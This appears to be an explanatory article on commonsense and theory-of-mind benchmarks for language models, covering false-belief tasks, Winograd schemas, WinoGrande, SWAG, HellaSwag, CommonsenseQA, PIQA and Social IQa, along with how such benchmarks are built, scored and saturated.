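# Commonsense and Social Reasoning Benchmarks for Language Models: What They Show about Theory of Mind

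## Commonsense, theory of mind and how language models are tested on them

Commonsense and social reasoning benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that test whether language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, can make the inferences people make in daily life. Researchers have built them since about 2012. Some cover objects and events, and others cover what people know, believe and want. Several of the tests come from child psychology. Early models scored close to chance, but later ones reach the human level on many of the same tests. People disagree about whether the higher scores reflect social understanding, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the tests work.

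Commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday inferences about objects, events and people that a speaker leaves unsaid. Readers of the sentence "Tom had left his umbrella in the car, so he reached the office soaked" infer that it was raining, though rain isn't mentioned, and they know that an umbrella in a car keeps nobody dry. Test designers turn such inferences into questions, mostly multiple-choice. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and model reasoning, reviews several sets of these questions, including one on the shape, material and use of household objects. In an older format, the Winograd schema, the test-taker must work out which person or thing a pronoun refers to.

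Readers will also guess that Tom is annoyed. To do so they need theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to predict behaviour from them. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who worked with chimpanzees. They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because attributing one to an individual allows a prediction about what that individual will do. They showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling to reach some bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She picked the right one in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted, but they conceded that this first experiment could not rule out simpler explanations, such as Sarah having met similar situations herself and chosen the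 familiar next step. The same kind of doubt applies to language models, and researchers do not agree on what "having" a theory of mind would mean for them.

### False-belief tasks

People can often predict what someone will do without any insight into that person's mind. Bloom and German (2000) give the example of an onlooker who knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees another person searching for food. The onlooker may expect the person to look in the basket just because the chocolate is there. The prediction becomes informative about the onlooker's understanding of the other person's mind when that person has a false belief. This is why the false-belief task uses a story in which a character believes something untrue, and the respondent must say what that character thinks or will do.

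In the *unexpected transfer* design, someone moves an object while its owner is away. Wimmer and Perner introduced it in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. His mother then moves it to a drawer, and the child being tested is asked where Maxi will look. The best-known version, from 1985, uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, where she last saw the marble. Experimenters usually add control questions about where the object was at first and where it is now, because an answer from a child who has lost track of the marble is weak evidence of whether the child understands what Sally believes.

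In the *unexpected contents* task, a child opens a crayon box and finds sweets. The experimenter then asks what Mary, who has never looked inside, will think is in the box. The correct answer is "crayons". Perner, Leekam and Wimmer devised the task for *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief* (1987), in which they asked whether young children fail false-belief tasks because they lack the concept of a false belief or for some lesser reason, such as forgetting the story or misunderstanding the question.

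Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies of such tasks. At two and a half, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. They were right about half the time at three years and eight months, and reliably better than guessing from four. The two designs were equally hard. The younger children's errors were systematic, in that they said Maxi would look where the chocolate really was.

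A respondent could pass all of these stories with the crude rule that the character is always mistaken. True-belief controls guard against this by changing the story minimally so that the character's belief is correct and the rule gives the wrong answer. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote both designs as text for language models and gave every story three controls. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate" and does not look inside. In the controls, Sam looks into the bag before reading the label, or the label is accurate, or a cousin phones and tells Sam what the bag contains. In the controls for the transfer stories, the character who was absent in the original watches the move, hears about it afterwards, or comes back to find the object in its old place. Kosinski also ran every version with the two objects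 or places swapped. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from November 2022, solved 60% of the tasks when only the false-belief stories counted and 20% when it also had to get the controls right.

A failed control does not always show a missing ability, though. Children aged about four to seven who pass false-belief tasks often fail the true-belief versions. *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart* (Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür, 2020) reports seven experiments on the reason. The proposed explanation is that the question is so easy that it seems odd to ask. If Maxi watched the chocolate go into the drawer, a child may wonder why an adult would ask where he thinks it is, suspect a trick and avoid the obvious answer. When the experimenter first said that some of the questions were meant for much younger children, the children passed both kinds of task under some conditions, but other attempts to make the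 question more natural did not help.

False-belief questions also differ in their order of belief, the number of minds nested in the question. In a story from *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017), Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. "Where will Murat look?" is a first-order question, and the answer is the drawer. If Murat saw the move through the window and Ayla did not notice him, he will look in the toy box, but the answer to the second-order question "Where does Ayla think Murat will look?" is still the drawer.

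A child who answers "toy box" to that last question might be reporting where Murat thinks the chocolate is or where it actually is. To tell these apart, Arslan and colleagues used a variant in which the mother in the story later moves the chocolate to the TV stand while both of her children are out, so that each level of reasoning produces a different answer. The 72 five- and six-year-olds tested answered correctly 17% of the time. About two-thirds of their wrong answers matched Murat's belief, which is one level of reasoning below what the question requires.

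Children pass second-order tasks one to three years after first-order ones. According to earlier research summarised in *Desires and beliefs* (Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues, 2025), children first pass at five or six, about 65% pass at seven, and they reach full success by eleven. These ages vary considerably with the wording and length of the story. Children start passing one classic second-order task at seven and a simplified one at five.

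### The models

Published results cover four broad types of language model. All of them work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first pretrain these models, which means training them to predict words in large amounts of text before any training on a particular task.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, Facebook's 2019 refinement of it, are trained to predict hidden tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. These models are not well suited to writing answers, so to give them a multiple-choice test, researchers add a small classifier that turns the model's internal summary of a text into a single number. They pair the question with each option and take the option with the highest number as the model's answer. The numbers are meaningless until the researchers fine-tune the whole system, which means training it further on examples of the task, often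 thousands of them. A high score therefore comes from a model that has already been trained on similar questions and may have learned patterns that the question writers introduced by accident.

GPT-style models, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), predict the next token from the ones before it, so they can continue any text. A researcher can therefore pose a task as a passage to continue, known as a prompt, without retraining the model. In Kosinski's prompt for the popcorn story, Sam telephones a friend to report finding a bag full of something. The prompt ends just before the word for the contents, which the model then predicts. A test is zero-shot if the prompt contains no worked examples and few-shot if it contains a handful.

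A GPT-style model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions. Instruction-tuned models, such as ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023), are trained further on requests paired with good replies, and usually on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Researchers can ask these models questions directly, which makes testing easier but also makes results sensitive to phrasing. Kosinski put "Complete the following story" before each task for these models but not for GPT-3.

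Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, are trained with reinforcement learning. Developers reward the model for correct final answers, and it learns to write out intermediate steps before answering. For a false-belief story, those steps may list who was in the room at each moment. Researchers had earlier achieved some of this effect by prompting models without this training to work step by step. Because four types of model appeared in seven years, a benchmark score is hard to interpret without the model's name and date.

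### How an answer becomes a score

Suppose a test item begins "Priya left the ice cream on the kitchen counter all afternoon. When she came back," and offers three endings. A GPT-style model assigns each word a probability given everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in an ending gives the probability of the whole ending, but the products are tiny, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A log-probability of 0 means the word is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely. The figures here are invented, and each word counts as one token.

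| Ending | Log-probability of each word | Total | Words | Total divided by words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it was fine | −0.6, −0.9, −3.0 | −4.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| it had melted into a puddle | −0.6, −1.2, −0.5, −1.6, −0.3, −1.8 | −6.0 | 6 | −1.0 |
| it had frozen harder | −0.6, −1.2, −5.2, −3.0 | −10.0 | 4 | −2.5 |

With the same probabilities, the model gets the item wrong if endings are ranked by total probability, which favours "it was fine", and right if they are ranked by the average per word, which favours "it had melted into a puddle". The total penalises long endings because each extra word multiplies it by another number below one. Dividing by length removes that penalty but favours endings that finish on a stock phrase, because several of their words are nearly certain. Neither rule is correct in general. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same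 dataset, and a comparison between models is fair only if it scores both by the same rule.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and then grade it. This is closer to how people use these systems, and it suits reasoning models, whose intermediate steps have no place in a comparison of fixed endings. But free-form answers are harder to grade. Kosinski had hundreds of thousands of responses to evaluate, and even "What is in the bag?" has many acceptable answers, so he worded the prompts to make the first word decisive. Even then, a model might respond that the detective in one story believes the container holds "valuable evidence", when the accepted answers were "bullets" or "pills". Kosinski marked such responses wrong but admitted that some were not clearly wrong. Option scoring avoids this problem because the model has to prefer one of the listed endings, even if it would never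 have written that ending itself.

### What a score can be compared with

The chance level is the score that pure guessing would earn, which is one in three for the ice-cream item and one in two for a question with two hiding places. Three-year-olds who score below 50% on Maxi's chocolate are following a consistent wrong rule. Strict scoring can push chance close to zero. Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 of its prompts correctly, which someone choosing between two words by coin flip would manage once in 65,536 attempts. But this makes the comparison with children less exact, because the percentages that Wellman and colleagues pooled count single questions.

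A human baseline is the score people get on the same items as the model. Researchers have often assumed it to be near 100%, but six-year-olds who fail true-belief controls show that this assumption can be wrong. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) recommends measuring the baseline. *Watson & Holmes* lists inconsistent human baselines, reliance on multiple choice and leaked test data among the common faults of reasoning benchmarks.

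Such leaks cause contamination, which means that test items or close copies of them are in a model's training data. The Sally-Anne story appears in many textbooks and web pages, so a model can complete it from memory. To avoid this, Kosinski had an assistant write new stories in August 2021 and tested models trained on data from before September of that year. New items protect a test only for a while. Hu and colleagues point out that a company can keep updating a closed model with the examples it failed, until it passes them without reasoning any differently about new ones.

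Even a clean score does not establish construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens, without considering what Anne believes. A model or a person can also answer incorrectly for reasons unrelated to understanding minds, such as a long or oddly worded story.

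A test has criterion validity if its scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. Psychologists have found some evidence of this in children, linking false-belief understanding to friendships, skill at lying and persuading, and how well they settle into school. Those links may not hold for language models, so researchers need to check whether models that do better on the Sally and Anne test also do better at, say, noticing that a colleague never received the email everyone else is discussing.

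## Pronoun and sentence-completion tests: Winograd schemas, WinoGrande and HellaSwag

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the original example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so readers rely on knowing that officials might refuse a permit because they fear violence or because the applicants advocate it.

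Around 2010, Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed using such pairs to test machines, and he made the full case with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. They offered the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. Judges find the Turing test hard to score, and programs can do well on it by evading questions. A pronoun question is easier to score because it has two options and only one is right.

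### Why surface statistics were supposed to fail

The main argument is that, because the sentences are paired, a program can beat chance only by using the word that changes between them. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun closest to the pronoun would choose the same noun in both sentences, but the right answer differs, so it would score 50% on average. The same is true of any other cue the two sentences share, such as which noun is the subject or which is more common.

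A program might still use that word to choose an answer without any reasoning, if the word is associated with one of the nouns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of pair that the designers ruled out for this reason. If some women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program needs only a list of what can be pregnant. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a program can answer by counting how often "racecar" and "fast" occur together. Both sentences in a pair also had to read so naturally that a person would not notice the ambiguity.

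The argument from pairing holds for any program. The rule against word associations was weaker, because the schema writers had to spot every association that a program might find, and they missed some. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), Trichelair and colleagues found that simple associations could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed, which a program can solve by associating "repaired" with roofs and "removed" with trees. A program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so the flaws that human readers could see cannot explain the much higher scores that came later, though subtler patterns might.

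Some schemas are about people's minds. In "Ann asked Mary what time the library closes, because she had forgotten", "she" refers to Ann, but replacing "because" with "but" makes it refer to Mary. Solving this by reasoning requires working out who lacked the information and who was expected to have it. Such items are simple, though, and Kocijan and colleagues know of only one schema in the collection that involves reasoning about what someone else believes or does not know. Even a perfect score is therefore little evidence of theory of mind.

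The collection stayed small because good schemas are hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of them, wrote about three an hour. Many ideas failed at the second sentence. For instance, he could not use "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish" because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book".

### From guessing to 90%

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held as a contest once, in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun questions taken from published writing, and the best got 58% right. Most of the others relied on knowledge their makers had entered for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones. Two years later, a rule-based system that searched the web for evidence scored 57.1% on the 273 schemas.

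Language models allowed a simpler method. The researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate and has the model compute the probability of each resulting sentence, as with the endings in the ice-cream example. If the model gives "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large" a higher probability than the version ending "because the suitcase is too large", its answer is "the trophy". GPT-2 reached 70.7% accuracy this way without training specifically on pronoun questions.

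BERT's early results depended heavily on the set-up. In *SuperGLUE* (2019), a collection of language tests, Wang and colleagues found that BERT did worse than simple baselines on a version of the Winograd task. People scored 100%, 35 points above the best model. The researchers blamed the shortage of training examples. In the same month, Kocijan and others reported that BERT scored 72.5% on the 273 schemas after they fine-tuned it on many similar pronoun puzzles.

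The table gives scores on those 273 sentences from two compilations, one by Kocijan and colleagues and one in *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019). WinoGrande's own, much larger set of questions appears below.

| System | Year | Practice on similar questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules plus web search | 2018 | None | 57.1% |
| Group of small language models | 2018 | None | 63.7% |
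| GPT-2 | 2019 | None | 70.7% |
| BERT | 2019 | Pronoun puzzles, some made automatically | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 1,886 questions written by students | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | About 40,000 WinoGrande questions | 90.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None | 88.3% |

The two RoBERTa rows show that the same pretrained model scored seven points higher after training on a larger set of similar questions. GPT-3 came close to the higher score without any such training, so the training was not essential. But Davis had put the schemas on the web years earlier, and GPT-3's training text may have included them.

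Whether these models matched people depends on the measurement of human accuracy. Two groups of people scored 92.1% and 96.5%. A third measurement gave 86.5%, which is below the scores of both RoBERTa and GPT-3, but it appeared in a footnote with no description of the method.

### What the challenge's designers concluded

Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which partly assesses their own work. They think the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but failed as a test of commonsense reasoning. They think they were wrong to assume that a program would need knowledge of the world to work out what a pronoun refers to, just because people use it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in an email in February 2011. He expected clever engineers to find tricks for this one kind of sentence without making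 progress on the general problem of understanding.

Part of their evidence is that models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the correct explanation for the choice. They also cite Elazar and colleagues (2021), who found that scores fell considerably under stricter marking and tighter control over training data. They also point to the nonsensical answers that language models of the time often gave to everyday questions.

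That evidence comes from models of about 2019 to 2022 and cannot settle what the models of late 2026 can do. The objection to the test itself is less dated because it does not depend on any model. A few hundred short sentences cover only a small part of everyday knowledge, and a correct answer to a two-way question does not show how the program reached it. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large collection of small, similar questions could be an adequate test. They would prefer open-ended answers about a long document, or a new task carried out from spoken or written instructions, although both are much harder to mark. They had considered asking for explanations in the original challenge but decided against it because explanations would also be harder to mark.

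### WinoGrande: more questions and an automatic filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether the 90% scores reflected common sense or quirks in a small dataset. They built WinoGrande, a set of 43,972 Winograd-style questions in which the model fills in a blank instead of interpreting a pronoun.

Crowdworkers wrote WinoGrande's questions as pairs of twin sentences and earned 40 cents per pair. To keep the stories varied, the researchers had them use a word from a randomly chosen article on WikiHow, a website of how-to guides, in both twins. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of its words with its twin. Some pairs were about two people of the same gender with different traits, feelings or social roles, and the rest were about two objects. Three other workers then checked each question. The researchers dropped questions that most of the checkers got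 wrong, that seemed ambiguous, or that the checkers could answer from just the words around the blank, which left about 53,000 of the original 77,000.

People cannot spot every pattern in 53,000 questions, so the researchers used AFLite, a version of adversarial filtering. Adversarial filtering builds a dataset by discarding or replacing items that a trained model finds easy.

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then throw those questions away. Use the resulting model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
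2. Choose 10,000 questions at random and train a simple linear classifier to guess the answer from the embedding alone. Test it on all the others. Do this 64 times, with a fresh random choice each time.
3. For each question, calculate the share of correct guesses among the classifiers that did not train on it.
4. Delete the 500 questions with the highest shares, provided that each share is at least 75%.
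5. Go back to step 2 with the questions that are left. Stop when a round finds fewer than 500 to delete.

In the first round, a typical question is in the test portion for about 50 of the 64 classifiers. If 45 of them classify it correctly, its share of correct guesses is 90% and it is a candidate for deletion, but if only 30 do, the share is 60% and it stays. The classifiers only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so if they keep getting a question right, its answer must follow a pattern that many other questions share.

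In one deleted pair, William climbs beginner walls and Jason climbs advanced ones because "he" is weak in one sentence and strong in the other. The negative word goes with the less impressive climber and the positive word with the better one, and enough other pairs followed this pattern for the classifiers to learn it. In a pair that was kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other. Neither wake-up time sounds good or bad in itself, so the pattern doesn't reveal the answer.

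The filter left 12,282 questions. Before filtering, the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option were clearly separate from those whose answer was the second. Filtering reduced a statistical measure of that separation from 2.53 to 0.12, whereas deleting questions at random left it at 2.51. But AFLite cannot separate questions that contain a shortcut from questions that RoBERTa could answer without one, since the answer could be visible in the embedding in either case. It also often deleted one twin and kept the other, which removed the protection that pairing had given the remaining question. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that about a third of the questions had no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%.

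On the filtered test questions, RoBERTa scored 79.1%, BERT scored 64.9%, and people scored 94.0% by majority vote of three workers. When the researchers showed RoBERTa only the words next to the blank and after it, it scored 50.0%, so the filter and the human checks had removed the simplest shortcuts.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on nearly 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had removed from the test for being too predictable. It scored 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 questions drawn from that mixture, but no better than chance when trained on the 9,248 questions that had passed the filter. It therefore needed the predictable questions to learn the task. The scores don't show whether RoBERTa learned something real about the world from them or patterns that survive in a weaker form in the test.

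Kocijan and colleagues also found plain mistakes in the filtered set. In one question, a doctor diagnoses one man with bipolar disorder and another with anxiety, and the test-taker must say who had terrible nerves. The original rules forbade questions that could be answered by this kind of association. Another question describes the tables as round, then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

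### SWAG and how a filtering round works

In a second family of tests, the test-taker predicts what happens next. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions built from pairs of consecutive captions from videos and films. The test-taker reads the first caption and the start of the second, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and chooses among four endings. The real ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one of the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

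When people write the wrong endings, they tend to leave stylistic clues, such as a typical length or favored words. Zellers and colleagues instead had a language model write 1,023 endings for each question, and used adversarial filtering to choose which to keep. In each round, they trained a model on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones. They then ran it on the other 20% and replaced wrong endings that it easily identified with others from the pool that it scored as more likely to be real.

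Here is one round of filtering for one question, with invented numbers. The question begins "A man cracks two eggs into a bowl. He" and has three wrong endings in use at a time. A higher score means that the filter model rates the ending as more likely to be real.

| Ending | Score | In use before | In use after |
|---|---|---|---|
| beats them with a fork (real) | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| rides the bowl down a hill | 0.15 | Yes | No |
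| hands the fork to the eggs | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| puts the bowl on his fork | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| drops the bowl into the eggs | 0.82 | No | Yes |
| pours the fork over them | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| eggs the bowl a man | 0.10 | No | No |

Before the round, the filter model gets the question right because the real ending has the highest score, 0.70. All three wrong endings count as easy because they score lower, and the procedure replaces two of them. A replacement only has to score higher than the ending it replaces, so the one at 0.55 qualifies even though it scores lower than the real ending. The one at 0.82 scores higher than the real ending, so the filter model now gets the question wrong. A person still gets it right, knowing that people don't drop bowls into eggs. The next round starts with a new random split and a newly trained filter model, so that the procedure also catches patterns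 the last model missed.

SWAG kept nine wrong endings per question at this stage and replaced two per round. Over many rounds, the filter model's accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then discarded gibberish and any machine-written endings that seemed better than the real one. When the dataset came out in August 2018, the best model Zellers and colleagues tried scored 59.2%, and five people voting together scored 88%.

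Two months later, Devlin and colleagues reported in *BERT* (2018) that their model scored 86.3%, above the 85.0% scored by a single expert, who was one of SWAG's authors. Both human figures come from only 100 questions, which gives them a margin of error of six or seven points, so the scores showed no clear difference between BERT and people.

### Why BERT solved SWAG, and what HellaSwag changed

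Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, examined why BERT, which was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, did so well on video captions. They removed the first caption and the start of the second, retrained BERT on the endings alone, and found that it still chose the right ending 74.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they kept the captions but shuffled the words in each ending, BERT scored less than ten points below its result on the intact questions. With no captions and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model had scored on the intact questions. No one can work out what happens next from a shuffled ending without its caption, so BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text.

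SWAG's weakness was the language model that wrote its endings. When the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT as the filter model, they could not push BERT's accuracy below about 75% on that model's endings, however many they swapped. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the wrong endings and the large version of BERT to filter them. It has 70,000 questions, 25,000 from video captions and 45,000 from WikiHow articles. Longer endings give the generator more chances to write something absurd, such as advice that drivers stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. This makes wrong endings easier for people to spot, but also easier for BERT. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on one-sentence endings, 40% on two sentences and 50% on three. The researchers chose two sentences, a length at which BERT still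 did badly and people found the nonsense obvious.

On the finished HellaSwag test, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. BERT often chose wrong endings that used words related to the topic. For an article on blaming technology for unfinished homework, it preferred an ending about flying at high speed on a plane with a laptop that would not charge. Training BERT on SWAG barely helped it on HellaSwag, where it scored 34.6%. If it had learned general knowledge of how events unfold from SWAG, it should have scored higher.

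The gap of nearly 50 points between BERT and people comes partly from how the researchers built the test. They removed endings that were easy for BERT, replaced endings that confused people, and kept the questions on which people agreed most. On the video questions, this selection raised human accuracy from 60% to 94%. Targeting BERT only partly explains the low machine score, since an older model that played no part in the filtering scored 59% on SWAG but 33.3% on HellaSwag. When a smaller BERT did the filtering, the large BERT scored 63%, which suggests how much a model gains when it is stronger than the filter.

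In 2019, Zellers and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need a billion hours of computing on a single graphics card, or more than 100,000 years, to reach the human level if methods and hardware did not improve. They also argued that solving a dataset does not mean solving the task, because researchers can use the new models to write and filter a harder version. They would consider the task solved only when researchers could no longer do this.

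### GPT-3, GPT-4 and saturation

Both datasets remained difficult for language models for a few years at most. OpenAI reported few-shot scores on HellaSwag of 79.3% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 95.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4's score, reported four years after the forecast, is within half a point of the human score.

Models with special training were the first to do well on WinoGrande. By 2021 UNICORN, built on Google's T5 model and fine-tuned on WinoGrande and other commonsense questions, had reached about 91%. General-purpose models took longer. GPT-3 scored 77.7%, slightly below the RoBERTa result of a year earlier. *WinoWhat* (2025), a later study of artifacts in the dataset, lists 80.2% for Meta's Llama 2 70B (2023), 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B (2024) and 87.5% for GPT-4. Because the answers to the test questions are not public, many such results use the 1,267 validation questions, where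 contamination is more likely. Contamination can raise scores, while mistakes in some questions limit how high a model can score without it.

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 language benchmarks, including WinoGrande and HellaSwag. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the statistical noise to be expected from a test of n questions:

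R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The saturation index, exp(−R²), is 1 when the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. The researchers call an index of 0.7 or more high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. The index doesn't use human scores, so models can saturate a test while still doing badly on it.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks more than five years old, which include WinoGrande and HellaSwag, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, although this difference alone could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Keeping the answers private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private answers.

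The figure of 29 depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The ordinary estimate of noise divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, to keep very large tests from being rated unsaturated just because of their size. Suppose the top five models scored between 86% and 90% on WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions. The formula gives a high index of 0.76. With the ordinary estimate, the index would be practically zero, and the same five scores would count as clearly different. When the researchers made this change across their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more dependable than their count of how many are saturated.

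## Question sets on everyday facts and social situations: CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa

WinoGrande and HellaSwag mix questions about people with questions about objects, so an overall score on either does not show which kind of knowledge a model has. Three other datasets from 2018 and 2019 are narrower. CommonsenseQA is mostly about where things are and what causes what, PIQA is about handling physical objects, and Social IQa is about people's motives and reactions.

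### CommonsenseQA and PIQA

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) is based on ConceptNet, a database of 32 million statements that each link two concepts by a relation, such as "gambler, capable of, lose money". Random wrong answers would be too easy to rule out, so the researchers looked for sets of three concepts that all have the same relation to a fourth. For example, ConceptNet lists "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley" as locations for "river". A crowdworker saw these four words and wrote three questions about rivers, each with a different location as its answer.

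One of these questions is where a person can stand on a river to watch falling water without getting wet. The correct answer is "bridge". The wrong answers are "waterfall", "valley", and two that the worker added, "stream" and "bottom".

CommonsenseQA has 12,247 questions with five options each. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five workers scored 88.9%. The large version of BERT, fine-tuned on the training questions, scored 55.9%. It scored 92.3% when the wrong answers were replaced with random concepts from ConceptNet, so most of the difficulty comes from how the wrong answers were chosen.

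BERT also did better on unfamiliar concepts than on familiar ones, scoring 63.6% when no concept from the test questions had appeared in training. This is surprising because learning facts about a concept should make other questions about it easier. Talmor and colleagues suspect that BERT had memorised links between a concept and one answer, which misled it when a new question about that concept had a different answer. In a hand-checked sample, BERT answered 78% of questions correctly when a word in the question hinted at the answer, as "laughs" hints at "humor", but only 24% when the answer had to meet two conditions and a wrong option met one of them. For example, if asked what to store a book in while travelling, it might pick the Library of Congress, which stores books but can't be taken on a trip.

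PIQA (Physical Interaction: Question Answering) was built to test everyday physical knowledge that people rarely write down, such as that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow. A model trained only on text may never learn such facts. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers links to Instructables, a website of how-to projects, because workers without such prompts kept writing about forks and hammers. Each worker wrote a goal, a solution that works and a similar one that doesn't. For the goal of making an outdoor pillow, the correct solution is to blow into a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band, and the wrong one replaces the trash bag with a tin can. In about 60% of the questions, the solutions differ by only one or two words.

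The researchers then ran AFLite, the filter used for WinoGrande, using BERT's embeddings. That left more than 16,000 training questions and about 5,000 for development and testing. Human workers who had already scored at least 90% on a qualifying task scored 94.9%. RoBERTa scored 77.1%, OpenAI's first GPT model 69.2% and BERT 66.8%. BERT usually beat GPT on other tests of the time, but it came last here because of the filter, as with HellaSwag.

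### Social IQa

The situations in Social IQa come from ATOMIC (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 877,000 short if-then statements about everyday causes and effects, such as "if X pays Y a compliment, then Y will likely return the compliment". Six of the nine types of statement concern the person who acts, including what that person intended, needed beforehand and will feel afterwards. The other three concern how the event affects other people and what they will feel and want to do.

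Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) turned these events into questions in *Social IQA*. For example, one crowdworker rewrote "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" as a sentence about Alex spilling food. A second worker added that the food was freshly prepared and made a huge mess, adapted a question from one of the nine types ("What will Alex want to do next?"), and wrote two right answers and two wrong ones. The right answer in the finished question is "mop up".

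Answers written to be wrong tend to have a recognisable style, which is how BERT solved SWAG. To avoid this, Sap and colleagues gave the same story to a different worker with a different question, "What did Alex need to do before this?" That worker wrote two correct answers, "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Both fit the story and were written by someone trying to be right, but they are wrong answers to the question of what Alex will do next. The researchers found that the words in these switched answers were much closer in emotional tone to the right answers than the words in the deliberately wrong answers were. Each finished question has one right answer and two wrong ones, which are the two of the four wrong candidates that the right answer least implies.

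Social IQa has 37,588 questions. People scored 84.4% on a sample of 900 test questions, and BERT-large scored 64.5% after fine-tuning on 33,410 others. The researchers also trained BERT with parts of each question missing and tested it on the development questions:

| What BERT-large could read | Correct |
|---|---|
| Story, question and answers | 66.0% |
| Story and answers | 52.1% |
| Question and answers | 52.7% |
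| Answers only | 45.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Switching the questions therefore left some clues in the answers. BERT scored about 33 points above chance with the full text and 12 points above chance when it saw only the three answers, so it could get more than a third of its advantage without the story or the question.

BERT did relatively well on questions about why someone acted, and worse on those about what a person will want to do next (29% of the questions) and how to describe someone (15%). The paper's main text lists questions about involuntary effects, such as what will happen to someone, among the harder ones, but a figure caption lists them among the easier ones. A later survey, *Commonsense Knowledge Reasoning and Generation with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), follows the caption.

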